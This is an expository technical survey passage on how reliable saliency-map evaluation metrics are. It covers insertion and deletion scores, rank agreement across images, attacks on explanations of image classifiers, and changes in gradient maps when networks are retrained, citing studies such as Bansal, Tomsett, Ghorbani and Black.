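Bansal and colleagues measured the effect on two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. SSIM measures how similar two maps are and equals 1 when they are identical.

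| Method and what varied | Training | SSIM between maps | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, seed | Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
| LIME, seed | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.455 ± 0.042 | 0.144 ± 0.022 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.433 ± 0.023 | 0.141 ± 0.012 |
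| SmoothGrad, number of copies | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | Adversarial | 0.98 | 0.275 ± 0.009 | 0.305 ± 0.010 |

Bansal and colleagues calculated the number after each ± in an unusual way. They took the SD of each image's scores across seeds or settings, then averaged these SDs over the images, so the number doesn't reflect differences between images.

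Across the methods and metrics Bansal and colleagues compared, scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the adversarially trained networks. SmoothGrad's SDs fell to about a quarter while its mean scores rose, so the lower SDs are not just a result of lower scores. LIME's SD for insertion barely changed. They suggest this is because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to individual pixels, whereas LIME removes whole patches. For Sliding Patch with widely different patch sizes, ResNet-50's maps were less alike after adversarial training (an SSIM of 0.69 instead of 0.82), although the insertion scores varied less. The evidence comes from two pairs of networks, each trained once, so it can't show how much the comparison would vary with other training seeds.

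Similar maps can also get different scores. When the patch size changed by one pixel, between 52 and 54, the maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 had an SSIM of 0.96. But the localization error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object, was 0.465 ± 0.118, so the SD was a quarter of the mean.

Averaging over a dataset removes most of the variation between explainer seeds. If LIME's seed changes each image's insertion score with an SD of 0.042, independently of the others, the average over 1,735 images has an SD of only 0.042/√1,735, or 0.001. Changes in settings that shift most images' scores in the same direction don't cancel out. When Bansal and colleagues compared dataset averages, changing the number of patches in LIME produced an SD 130 times as large as changing the seed, and changing the number of optimization steps in Meaningful Perturbation produced one 74 times as large.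 A published average can therefore change very little with a new seed, even though two runs on the same medical scan may produce different maps.

### Comparing maps before and after an attack

Other metrics compare two maps instead of grading one. Researchers use them to find out whether an explanation survives a small change to the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, designed attacks that change the map without changing the model's answer:

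maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class

I(x) is the saliency map of image x, δ is the perturbation and D measures the difference between the maps of x and x + δ. One attack lowers the scores of the k most important pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifts saliency towards a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes up to 300 small steps and keeps the most altered map for which the predicted class is unchanged.

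The simplest way to compare two maps is top-k overlap, the share of one map's k highest-scored pixels that are also in the other's top k. Some papers instead use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of shared pixels by the number in either set. An overlap of o corresponds to an IoU of o/(2 − o), so an overlap of 0.50 is an IoU of 0.33. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses the IoU of the top 20% of pixels to compare maps before and after quantization, which stores a network's weights with less precision. Two unrelated maps would have an IoU of about 0.11 by this measure, which is the baseline for judging a low score.

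Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in two saliency maps. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation between the pixels' ranks in the two maps. Kendall's is the share of pixel pairs in the same order in both maps minus the share in the opposite order. Unlike top-k overlap, both versions give as much weight to the order of unimportant background pixels as to the order of important ones.

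The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to compare photographs. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025), which uses it to compare saliency maps with areas marked by people, gives the formula:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of each map, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM is usually an average over small windows, as *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) describes. In a window where both maps are blank, SSIM is 1 because only the constants remain. If two maps are blank in the same 80% of windows and have an SSIM of zero in the rest, their overall SSIM is 0.8, although they disagree everywhere that either highlights anything.

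Local sensitivity also takes into account how much the image changed:

sensitivity = ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where x′ is the altered image. A low value is good. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DANCE*, applied it to maps under Ghorbani's three attacks, after setting the top 20% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. If m pixels drop out of the top 20% and m others replace them, the numerator is √(2m). This puts a limit on it, which raw saliency scores don't have, but the near-zero denominators discussed earlier can still make the ratio very large.

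### Why some maps collapse and others hardly move

A gradient map shows how steeply the model's output changes with each pixel. How much a small change to the image alters the map depends on how quickly those slopes change near the image. Ghorbani and colleagues express this with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, so that a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, H is zero and no attack can alter the map.

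They also work out the simplest curved case, S = g(w·x), where a function g bends a single weighted sum. The attack δ = ε × sign(w) changes each pixel's gradient by the relative amount

ε × ‖w‖₁ × g″/g′

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum generally grows with the number of pixels, which helps to explain why the attacks worked better on ImageNet images than on the much smaller ones of CIFAR-10. The ratio g″/g′ depends on where the image lies on the curve, so the same attack can have a large effect on one image and none on another.

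In this model, however, every pixel's gradient changes by the same factor, so the pixels stay in the same order. Top-k overlap and rank correlation therefore remain perfect, while local sensitivity on the raw gradients detects a change. An attack can reorder the pixels only if the network has several units whose slopes change at different inputs. Many networks consist of units that switch on or off, which makes the output close to piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next. A small perturbation leaves the saliency map unchanged if the image is well inside a piece, but may change it completely if the image is close to a border.

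The SD across such images can easily exceed the mean. If three maps out of ten keep 90% of their top pixels and seven keep 10%, the overlap is 0.34 ± 0.39 (mean ± SD). Differences in attack success can also produce a large SD. Suppose an attack fails on a fifth of the images, leaving their maps unchanged, and reduces the overlap to 0.20 on all the others. The overlap is then 0.36 ± 0.32 over all images, but 0.20 ± 0 if the failures are left out. When a successful attack changes the prediction, the map may also switch to explaining a different class.

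Ghorbani and colleagues tested three saliency methods on 512 ImageNet photographs. With every method, even random changes of ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels still in the top 1,000. Their deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. They stress that such instability doesn't make the saliency method wrong. The maps can accurately describe the network's gradient at both the original and the changed image while the network itself is unstable.

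### What the published spreads cover

Tables of these metrics don't always include a spread, and the spreads they do include can come from very different sources. Ghorbani and colleagues plot their averages and give no table of standard deviations. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports Kendall correlations between maps before and after an attack, but only as averages over 200 images. *XSPA* (2026), which presents an attack that alters pixels in an X-shaped pattern, does give standard deviations, but its SSIM compares the original and altered images, not their saliency maps.

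| Source | Metric | What the reported figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Top-1,000 overlap, rank correlation | Averages over 512 images, in plots |
| *Proper Network Interpretability* | Kendall correlation | Mean over 200 images, no SD |
| Bansal and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, localization | SD over explainer seeds or settings for each image, averaged over images |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, their own metric | Apparently the SD over 15 pairs of dataset and network |
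| *XSPA* | SSIM between images | SD over three seeds, after averaging 300 images |
| *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* | IoU of the top 20% of pixels | Mean over images |

*XSPA* reports tiny SDs for SSIM, with 0.97285 ± 0.00003 for its own attack and 0.96060 ± 0.00007 for the competing attack. It also gives a 95% interval for the difference, from 0.0113 to 0.0132, based on resampling the images. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.0005, several times either SD.

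In the table by Nieradzik and colleagues, some SDs exceed the mean. Blur Integrated Gradients, for example, has a deletion score of 0.266 ± 0.353. The caption doesn't define the ±, but the means are averages over the 15 pairs, so the SDs are probably computed over those pairs too. The map of random values has a deletion score of 0.302 ± 0.276. Random values explain nothing, so this SD must come mainly from differences in how the networks and datasets react to blacked-out pixels, not in how well the map explains the networks. Much of the spread in the other rows probably has the same origin.

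## What a wide spread across images says about a saliency metric

Suppose a paper scores a saliency method by how much better its maps do than a random order of pixels, and reports 0.27 ± 0.44 (mean ± SD across images). Such a result could be evidence for or against three different claims:

- On average, the method does better than a random order.
- The method does better than a random order on one particular image.
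- The method scores higher than a rival method on most images.

An average over many images can be precise even if the scores vary widely from image to image, so an SD of 0.44 doesn't rule out a clear average advantage over random. But it does make a good map for the next image less certain. We can infer almost nothing from the SD about which of two methods usually scores better, because that depends on whether their scores are high and low on the same images.

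### An average over thirty forecasts

Those two numbers come from a test on sales figures rather than images. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained one network to forecast grocery sales for 174,685 series, each the daily sales of one product in one shop. For 30 series drawn at random, Kechyn estimated how much each input contributed to the forecast, then ran deletion and insertion tests. These work as they do for images, except that deletion measures how far the forecast moves and insertion measures how quickly the original forecast returns. In both tests, a series' score is the gap between the curve for inputs ranked by contribution and the curve for inputs in random order, so a score of zero means the ranking is no better than random.

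| Test | Mean gap | SD across series | Reported t | Share worse than random, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 18% |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 3.29 | 27% |

The t value is the mean divided by its standard error:

t = mean / (SD/√n) = 0.217 / (0.24/√30) = 0.217 / 0.044 = 4.95

For insertion, the same calculation gives 3.37 instead of the reported 3.29. The two values agree if Kechyn divided by n for the printed SD but by n − 1 for the test. Either way, the average advantage over random is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.00003 for deletion and 0.003 for insertion), although the SD is larger than the mean in both tests.

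The last column shows how different the result is for a single series. In a normal distribution with a mean of 0.271 and an SD of 0.44, 27% of the values are below zero, which would be about eight of the 30 series. But there is no evidence that the gaps are normally distributed. If a few series have very large gaps, all the others could be small but positive. At the other extreme, Cantelli's inequality allows a share of up to SD²/(SD² + mean²) below zero, which is 55% for deletion and 72% for insertion. A count of the series that did worse than random would have given the actual share. Kechyn claims faithfulness only for the population of series and warns against assuming that every forecast is explained equally well.

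With more images, a smaller mean relative to the SD is enough for significance. Because t equals (mean/SD) × √n, a test on 10,000 images would reach t = 2 with a mean only 0.02 times the SD. If the scores were normal, the method would beat a random order on just 50.8% of the images. A highly significant result on a large test set can therefore come from maps that beat a random order on barely more than half the images. Kechyn's ratios of 0.90 and 0.62 are much higher than 0.02.

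This small, single-author preprint tests one trained network on one dataset. Kechyn repeated the tests five times with different background examples for SHAP, and the gaps stayed significant each time. But the repeats apparently used the same 30 series, so they don't show whether the gaps would hold for others. The paper also proposes a new way of dividing a forecast among groups of inputs, but the tests seem to rank the inputs by their SHAP scores. If so, the results support SHAP more than the new method.

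### Identical rows, opposite winners

For the claim that one method usually beats another, even the exact mean and SD of both are not enough. Here are three invented methods on five images, with high scores being good:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 ± 0.32 |
| Method B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.45 ± 0.32 |
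| Method C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.32 |

Method A beats B on every image but loses to C on four images out of five. A's mean is higher than C's only because C fails badly on image 5. A published table would show the same numbers for B and C, so a reader would need an image-by-image comparison to see how differently they compare with A.

With more than two methods, a researcher can ask how well the images agree on the whole ranking. Tomsett and colleagues took a statistic for this from psychological testing, where several raters often assess the same people and their verdicts should agree. In their version, each image is a rater that ranks the saliency methods. Krippendorff's α (alpha) compares how much the raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

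α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if the images disagree systematically.

In an example with three methods and three images, the methods rank in the order A, B, C on two images and B, A, C on the third. Disagreement is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on each pair of images. For A, whose ranks are 1, 1 and 2, it is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. It is also 0.67 for B and 0 for C, so the average is 0.44. The chance level is the average squared difference between all pairs of the nine ranks, which is 1.5. This gives α = 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70.

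When there are many images and no ties, α is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. A value of 0.48 for five methods means that a method's rank typically differs by about 1.4 places from one image to another, compared with 2.0 if the rankings were random.

### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues tested an ordinary image classifier with 86% accuracy. Besides gradient × input and SHAP, they used two saliency methods that never give negative scores: sensitivity analysis, which uses only the size of the gradient, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. They used the edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control because its maps look like those of real saliency methods.

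The α values below are for AOPC after 100 removals and for faithfulness correlation. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
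| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Removing more pixels raised α from 0.29 after 20 removals to 0.48, the highest value, after 100. That highest value depends on the edge detector, which usually ranked low and so made the rankings more consistent across images. Without it, the rankings of the four real methods are less consistent.

Low agreement between single images doesn't make the average ranking unstable. The Spearman–Brown formula applies here too, with images as the test items. Even with an α of 0.04, the reliability of a ranking averaged over 10,000 images is

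10,000 × 0.04 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.04) = 0.998

On another 10,000 images of the same kind, the methods would almost certainly rank in nearly the same order. Tomsett's team conclude that global scores are an unreliable guide to how the methods will do on future images, which is true for any single image but not for the average over a new test set.

More images can't resolve a conflict between two metrics, though. The researchers got two precise but nearly opposite rankings, depending on which pixels they removed first. When they started with the most relevant pixels, gradient × input and SHAP took the top places. When they started with the least relevant, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

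The metrics also disagreed about individual maps. A good map should score high on both faithfulness correlation and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, but the Spearman correlation between these scores across images ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis. The two versions of AOPC had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77. Because a good map scores high on one version and low on the other, these positive correlations mean that maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The most likely reason is that some images lose their predicted class easily, whichever pixels are removed, and this affects both scores more than the quality of the map does.

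### Hard images or an unreliable metric

Tomsett and colleagues point out that a wide spread may be perfectly legitimate, because some images may be harder to explain than others. A good metric should reflect this. An additive model like the one for seeds and inputs, with saliency methods in place of seeds, helps to separate hard images from other causes:

score = overall mean + method effect + image effect + method-by-image interaction

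If some images are hard for every method, the image effect is large, and the methods' scores rise and fall together. With V for variance as before, the correlation between two methods across images is

correlation = V(image) / [V(image) + V(interaction)]

The image effect has no influence on α, because moving all the methods up or down by the same amount leaves their ranking on that image unchanged. What matters for α is how far apart the methods are compared with the interaction:

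α ≈ V(method) / [V(method) + V(interaction)]

These formulas are exact only for raw scores with equal variances, so for rankings they are a rough guide. Together, the two numbers distinguish four situations:

| Correlation between methods | α | Likely situation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some images are harder, but the ranking is stable | Invented methods A and B |
| High | Low | Some images are harder, and the methods are close together | AOPC, most relevant first |
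| Low | High | The methods are far apart, and each finds different images hard | Mosaics of cats and cars, described below |
| Low | Low | The ranking changes from image to image | Faithfulness correlation |

For AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, the average correlation between the four real methods was as high as 0.67, so about two thirds of the variance across images is common to all four and can't be a sign that any one method is erratic. For faithfulness correlation, the average was only 0.13 to 0.18, so most of the spread is either specific to one method on one image or noise.

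A shared image effect can come from something other than difficulty, such as the network's confidence, which limits how high AOPC can go for every method. A large interaction between image and method doesn't prove that the metric is at fault. If SHAP really is more faithful on some images and gradient × input on others, even a perfect metric would have a low α.

Noise is easier to identify, because a researcher can score the same map again with new random colours or a new random choice of pixels. Psychologists call the consistency of such repeated scores test–retest reliability. Tomsett's team did not measure it because their network and saliency methods were deterministic, but their metrics used random draws. In one case, switching from the mean colour to random colours lowered α from 0.48 to 0.22, and they suggest the added randomness may be the cause. Scoring the same maps repeatedly would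 have shown how much of the drop came from that randomness.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) give an example of a wide spread with a stable ranking in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes, and used each saliency method to explain the network's "tabby" prediction. Their main metric, precision, is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two tabby pictures. Saliency spread evenly over the mosaic would score 0.5.

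α was 0.88 for eight saliency methods applied to ResNet-50 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, well above any value in the earlier experiment. Most correlations between methods were close to zero, however, and the highest was 0.54. The ranking of the methods was similar across images, but which images were difficult depended on the method. On 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes, α was still 0.71, although some of the scores ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

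The agreement depended on the network and the images as well as the metric. With an older network, VGG11, α fell to 0.56 on both sets of mosaics. For mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, it was 0.25 with ResNet-50 and 0.14 with VGG11. When the network can hardly distinguish the two halves of a mosaic, there may be no correct location for the saliency. A value of α from one paper therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same metric on another network or dataset. Tomsett's team say the same of their own low values, which come from one network and one task, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own data.

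### Maps that ought to fail

Another way to test a metric is to give it maps that nobody would accept as explanations. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared nine saliency methods with three dummies: random values, an edge detector, and a blurred central spot that is the same for every image. The comparison used six faithfulness metrics and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the six metrics consistently gave all three dummies poor ranks. Deletion, called pixel flipping in the paper, gave random maps a good rank with ResNet-50. Another metric ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

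The central spot may not be a fair test on photographs, since the main object is often in the middle and the spot may cover pixels that the network uses. Random maps don't have this problem because they don't favor the middle of the image.

Stassin's team also repeated the faithfulness metrics with four baseline values (black, white, random and uniform) and compared the resulting rankings of the methods using Kendall's correlation. A correlation of τ means that a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of methods are in the same order in both rankings. For the metric that removes square patches instead of single pixels, τ was always above 0.85, so at least 92% of pairs kept their order. For deletion, τ was sometimes below 0.2, so less than 60% of pairs kept their order, when chance would give 50%. These rankings came from averages over 2,000 images, so the scatter between images probably explains little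 of the disagreement, and the SD in a results table does not reveal it.

Researchers can also test a metric by disturbing the image or the network instead of the saliency map. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of this kind called MetaQuantus. It first adds noise too weak to change the network's prediction, for example at most 0.001 per pixel, and checks that the metric's scores and its ranking of saliency methods stay the same. It then adds noise strong enough to change the prediction and checks that the scores change and get worse. The final score is the average of the four checks, each scored from 0 to 1.

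The table shows the paper's ImageNet results for two metrics, averaged over noise in the image and noise in the network's weights. This version of faithfulness correlation removes pixels in groups instead of one at a time. The column for random numbers follows from the paper's definitions of the four checks but is not in the paper.

| Check | Random numbers | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
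|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar under weak noise | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ranking stays the same under weak noise | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Scores change under strong noise | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Scores get worse under strong noise | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Faithfulness correlation did barely better than a metric that returns random numbers. With three saliency methods to rank, a method would keep its rank by chance a third of the time, and the observed rate was 0.34. An imperceptible change to the image was enough to change the ranking completely.

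Pixel flipping did much better, averaging 0.70 against a realistic maximum of around 0.88. The maximum is limited because the two checks of whether scores change use p-values from a statistical test. If weak noise has no systematic effect, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a metric can get more than about 0.5 on the first check only if its scores hardly change at all. But pixel flipping also gave random maps a good rank in the experiment by Stassin and colleagues, so it can behave sensibly under noise and still rank a useless map well.

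### Scoring a map against its reverse

A score for one image is hard to judge without knowing what other maps of the same image would get. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) gives an example in which maps of two different images have the same pixel-flipping score, but one is better than most possible maps of its image and the other is average. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the score of a random map, as Kechyn did with random orders, but a single random map may be good or bad by chance, which adds noise to the difference. Eiras-Franco's team instead subtract the score of the reversed map, which ranks the pixels in the opposite order.

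The five-pixel example from the previous section shows why this works. With black as the baseline value, the map's deletion AUC is 0.218, and removing the pixels in the reverse order gives 0.482. The average of the two is 0.35, which is also the average over all 120 possible orders. These averages always match when the model's output is a weighted sum, because the effect of removing a pixel early in one order is offset by removing it late in the reverse order. The gap of 0.264 is therefore exactly twice the map's lead over an average order, so the lead can be calculated without drawing random orders. Real networks aren't weighted sums, so for them this calculation is an approximation.

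Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the approximation on a small dataset with ten input variables, for which they could score all 3,628,800 possible orders. Within each of five inputs, ranking explanations by the gap between their score and the reversed map's score gave the same order as the original metric for 85% of pairs. Subtracting the scores of random maps instead took more than six random maps per explanation to match this, and over three times as many metric calculations. In one of their two experiments with MetaQuantus, using the reversed map instead of one random map raised the score of pixel flipping from 0.579 to 0.801. Faithfulness correlation barely improved in their other tests. They attribute this to its instability, which is consistent with its near-random result above.

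The reversed map makes a single image's score easier to interpret, but it doesn't fix the metric's other problems. In the five-pixel example, the original map still scores better with black, by 0.264 to 0.224, and the map with pixels 1 and 2 swapped still scores better with grey, by 0.104 to 0.084.

### Why a reliable metric can still be wrong

Reliability is about whether a metric gives consistent results, and validity about whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. There is a simple mathematical link between them. If a share r of the variance in a set of scores is lasting and the rest is noise, the scores correlate with their own lasting part at √r. They can't correlate more strongly than that with anything the noise is unrelated to, including true faithfulness:

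correlation with true faithfulness ≤ √r

Suppose one true ranking of the saliency methods holds for every image. With an α of 0.48, the ranking from a single image could have a correlation of at most about 0.69 with the true ranking. With an α of 0.98, the limit is 0.99, but the actual correlation could still be zero, because the metric may be consistently measuring something other than faithfulness.

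Fresz and colleagues report an α of 0.98 for a metric called sensitivity on the mosaics of mountain dogs. Sensitivity is the positive saliency on the target pictures divided by all the saliency there, positive and negative. A method that never gives negative scores therefore gets a 1 on every mosaic, wherever it puts its saliency. Of the four methods they compared, B-cos gives hardly any negative scores, while integrated gradients gives about as many negative as positive ones and so stays near 0.5. The near-perfect agreement probably reflects this difference in the share of negative scores. On the same mosaics, precision, which depends on where the saliency falls, had an α of only 0.24 for these four methods.

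A method can also get a perfect precision score without explaining anything. Fresz's team note that always marking a single pixel of the right picture would be enough. Robustness metrics, which reward maps for staying the same when the image changes slightly, are even easier to game. In the tests by Stassin and colleagues, the fixed spot in the middle got the best possible score on two of them because it never changes.

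Proving that a saliency metric is valid would require saliency maps known to be correct. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make such maps by generating images from explicit rules, so that they would know which pixels mattered. They could do this only for very simple models, and the results poorly predicted how the metrics behaved on a real network.

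## Saliency maps that change when the model is retrained

Even a saliency method that describes every network perfectly can produce a different map after retraining, because the new network may use different features. This can happen even when the two networks are equally accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, while a gradient map depends on how that score changes with each feature.

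### Equal labels, arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove how little the labels determine. Take any classifier with two classes, and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. For any distance w, however small, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, but has the gradient of g at every input further than w from the decision boundary. The proof builds this classifier in three steps:

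1. Divide the inputs into regions in which the label is constant.
2. In each positive region, add a constant to g that makes it positive throughout. In each negative region, subtract a constant that makes it negative. Constants don't affect the gradient.
3. Within w of the boundary, multiply the result by d/w, where d is the distance to the boundary. The function then reaches zero at the boundary, so the pieces join up.

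Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The original classifier's score is x₁, so the label is positive when x₁ is positive. If g is x₂, the second classifier's score is x₂ + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and x₂ − 1.1 where it is negative. With w = 0.01, step 3 affects only 1% of the square. Everywhere else, a gradient map assigns all the importance to x₁ for the first classifier and to x₂ for the second, even though the two classifiers always agree on the label.

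The gradients can differ because only the sign of the score is fixed. If two networks gave the same scores throughout a neighbourhood, their gradients there would be the same. The theorem doesn't cover methods that make larger changes to the input. Moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.5 flips the label of both classifiers, so a method that replaces features with values from other inputs, such as SHAP, could still detect that x₁ matters.

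The theorem proves that such pairs of classifiers exist, but not that training ever produces them. Experiments are needed to measure how often gradients differ in practice.

### How much trained networks agree

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tabular datasets, and 200 on each of two image datasets. They then compared the gradient maps of randomly drawn pairs of networks on the same test inputs. For the tabular data, they drew 24 networks, giving 276 pairs. As a baseline, they compared the same network's maps for different inputs.

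| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: same input, different seeds | Top-5 overlap: different inputs, same network | Correlation: same input, different seeds | Correlation: different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Warfarin (dose) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
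| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

On German Credit, two networks shared an average of about 1.4 of the five most important features for the same applicant (0.27 × 5). Two random sets of five would share 0.4, since the data have 61 columns. Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers turned 20 attributes into 61 columns, with a separate column for each category. Two networks that use different categories of the same attribute therefore count as disagreeing.

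German Credit is also a poor example of networks that make the same predictions but have different explanations. For 57% of the test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks predicted different labels. Seizure, a dataset of recordings of electrical activity in the brain, is a better example. The networks' predictions differed on only 6% of its inputs, yet the top-5 overlap was 0.12, slightly below the baseline. Here too, the overlap may exaggerate the difference between explanations, because the 178 features are successive readings of one signal, and neighbouring readings probably carry similar information.

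At the other extreme, the correlation was 0.93 on Adult and 0.92 on Colon. All the Colon networks started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, so fewer things depended on the seed. The networks for German Credit and Seizure had three hidden layers, while those for the other three tabular datasets had one or two. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

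Changes in feature rankings between retrained models do not show up in the accuracy figures. On Taiwanese Credit, accuracy was 82.0% with an SD of 0.1 points across 500 seeds, but about a quarter of the top five features changed from one network to another. Even with the same seed, leaving a single example out of the training data reduced the top-5 overlap on German Credit to 0.49.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. On Fashion-MNIST, one network's maps of different images were more similar by SSIM (0.50) than two networks' maps of the same image (0.25). Top-5 overlap gave the opposite result, although five pixels are a very small part of an image.

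### Thirteen corals and 90,579 features

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) reports a far more extreme case. The task was to tell from molecular measurements whether a coral had been in heated water. The data had 90,579 features but only 13 samples, all from a single coral colony. Four small encoder networks each processed one type of measurement, and a fifth network combined their outputs. Victor used gradient saliency to choose 1,300 features and compared the choices across 20 seeds, using a stability index that is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical sets.

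| Selection method | Different seeds, same training samples | Same seed, different training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| t-test | 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.73 |

The t-test scores 1.00 automatically because it compares the two groups of corals directly and doesn't use a seed. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison. Any two of the training sets there shared 11 of their 12 samples, and the t-test still chose features much more consistently than saliency did.

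Saliency maps agreed more when the seed stayed the same, which suggests that the chosen features depended mainly on the initial weights. Victor computed the scores after only 20 training steps at a low learning rate, when the encoders had barely changed from their random initialization. The maps may have been accurate for encoders that had learned so little.

With the saliency-selected features, the system had an AUROC of 0.904, meaning that it gave a heated sample a higher score than an unheated one about 90% of the time. The same number of randomly selected features gave an AUROC of 0.902, so good predictions did not reveal the problem. Thirteen samples are far too few to say how gradient saliency behaves in general, and a longer warm-up might have given a different result. The experiment illustrates the risk of treating salient features as biological markers when nobody has repeated the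 selection with another seed.

### Averaging the maps of several networks

One remedy is to train several networks and average their maps. Black and colleagues found that this doubled agreement on their main measures, on average across datasets, and that agreement kept rising as the ensemble grew from one network to 20.

The Spearman–Brown formula applies here too, with networks in place of test images, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to one seed. For German Credit, where maps from two single networks have an average correlation of 0.28, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.66 between the averages of two groups of five maps and 0.85 for groups of 15. Black's team describe the increase as linear, but it has to flatten out because a correlation can't exceed 1.

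They also propose a *selective ensemble*, which gives no answer when its networks' votes are too close. It tests the votes for the two leading classes against a fair coin toss and answers only if the p-value is at most 0.05. Five networks cannot meet this standard, since even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With ten networks and two classes, at least nine have to agree. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1.4% to 3.6% of inputs elsewhere. Leaving out these unstable inputs made the remaining explanations more consistent, most noticeably on German Credit.

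The averaged map explains the ensemble, not any single network in it. A bank that uses one network can't replace that network's unstable explanation with an average over 15 networks, because the other 14 don't affect its decisions. To use the averaged map, it would have to make its decisions with the whole ensemble. Averaging also preserves any error that all the maps share, so two ensembles can produce very similar maps that are both misleading.

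### A summary that stays stable

A conclusion drawn from many maps can be stable even if the individual maps are not. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tested whether a network relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. They trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs of faces, of which 9,950 showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. The network could therefore do well by recognising gender instead of hair. Their method, OSCAR, works as follows:

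1. Train two more networks, one to predict gender and one to recognise blond hair from more balanced data.
2. Divide every saliency map into blocks and rank the blocks by their average saliency.
3. Take each block's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Correlate the rankings of the suspect network and the gender network, after removing what the balanced network's ranking can explain.

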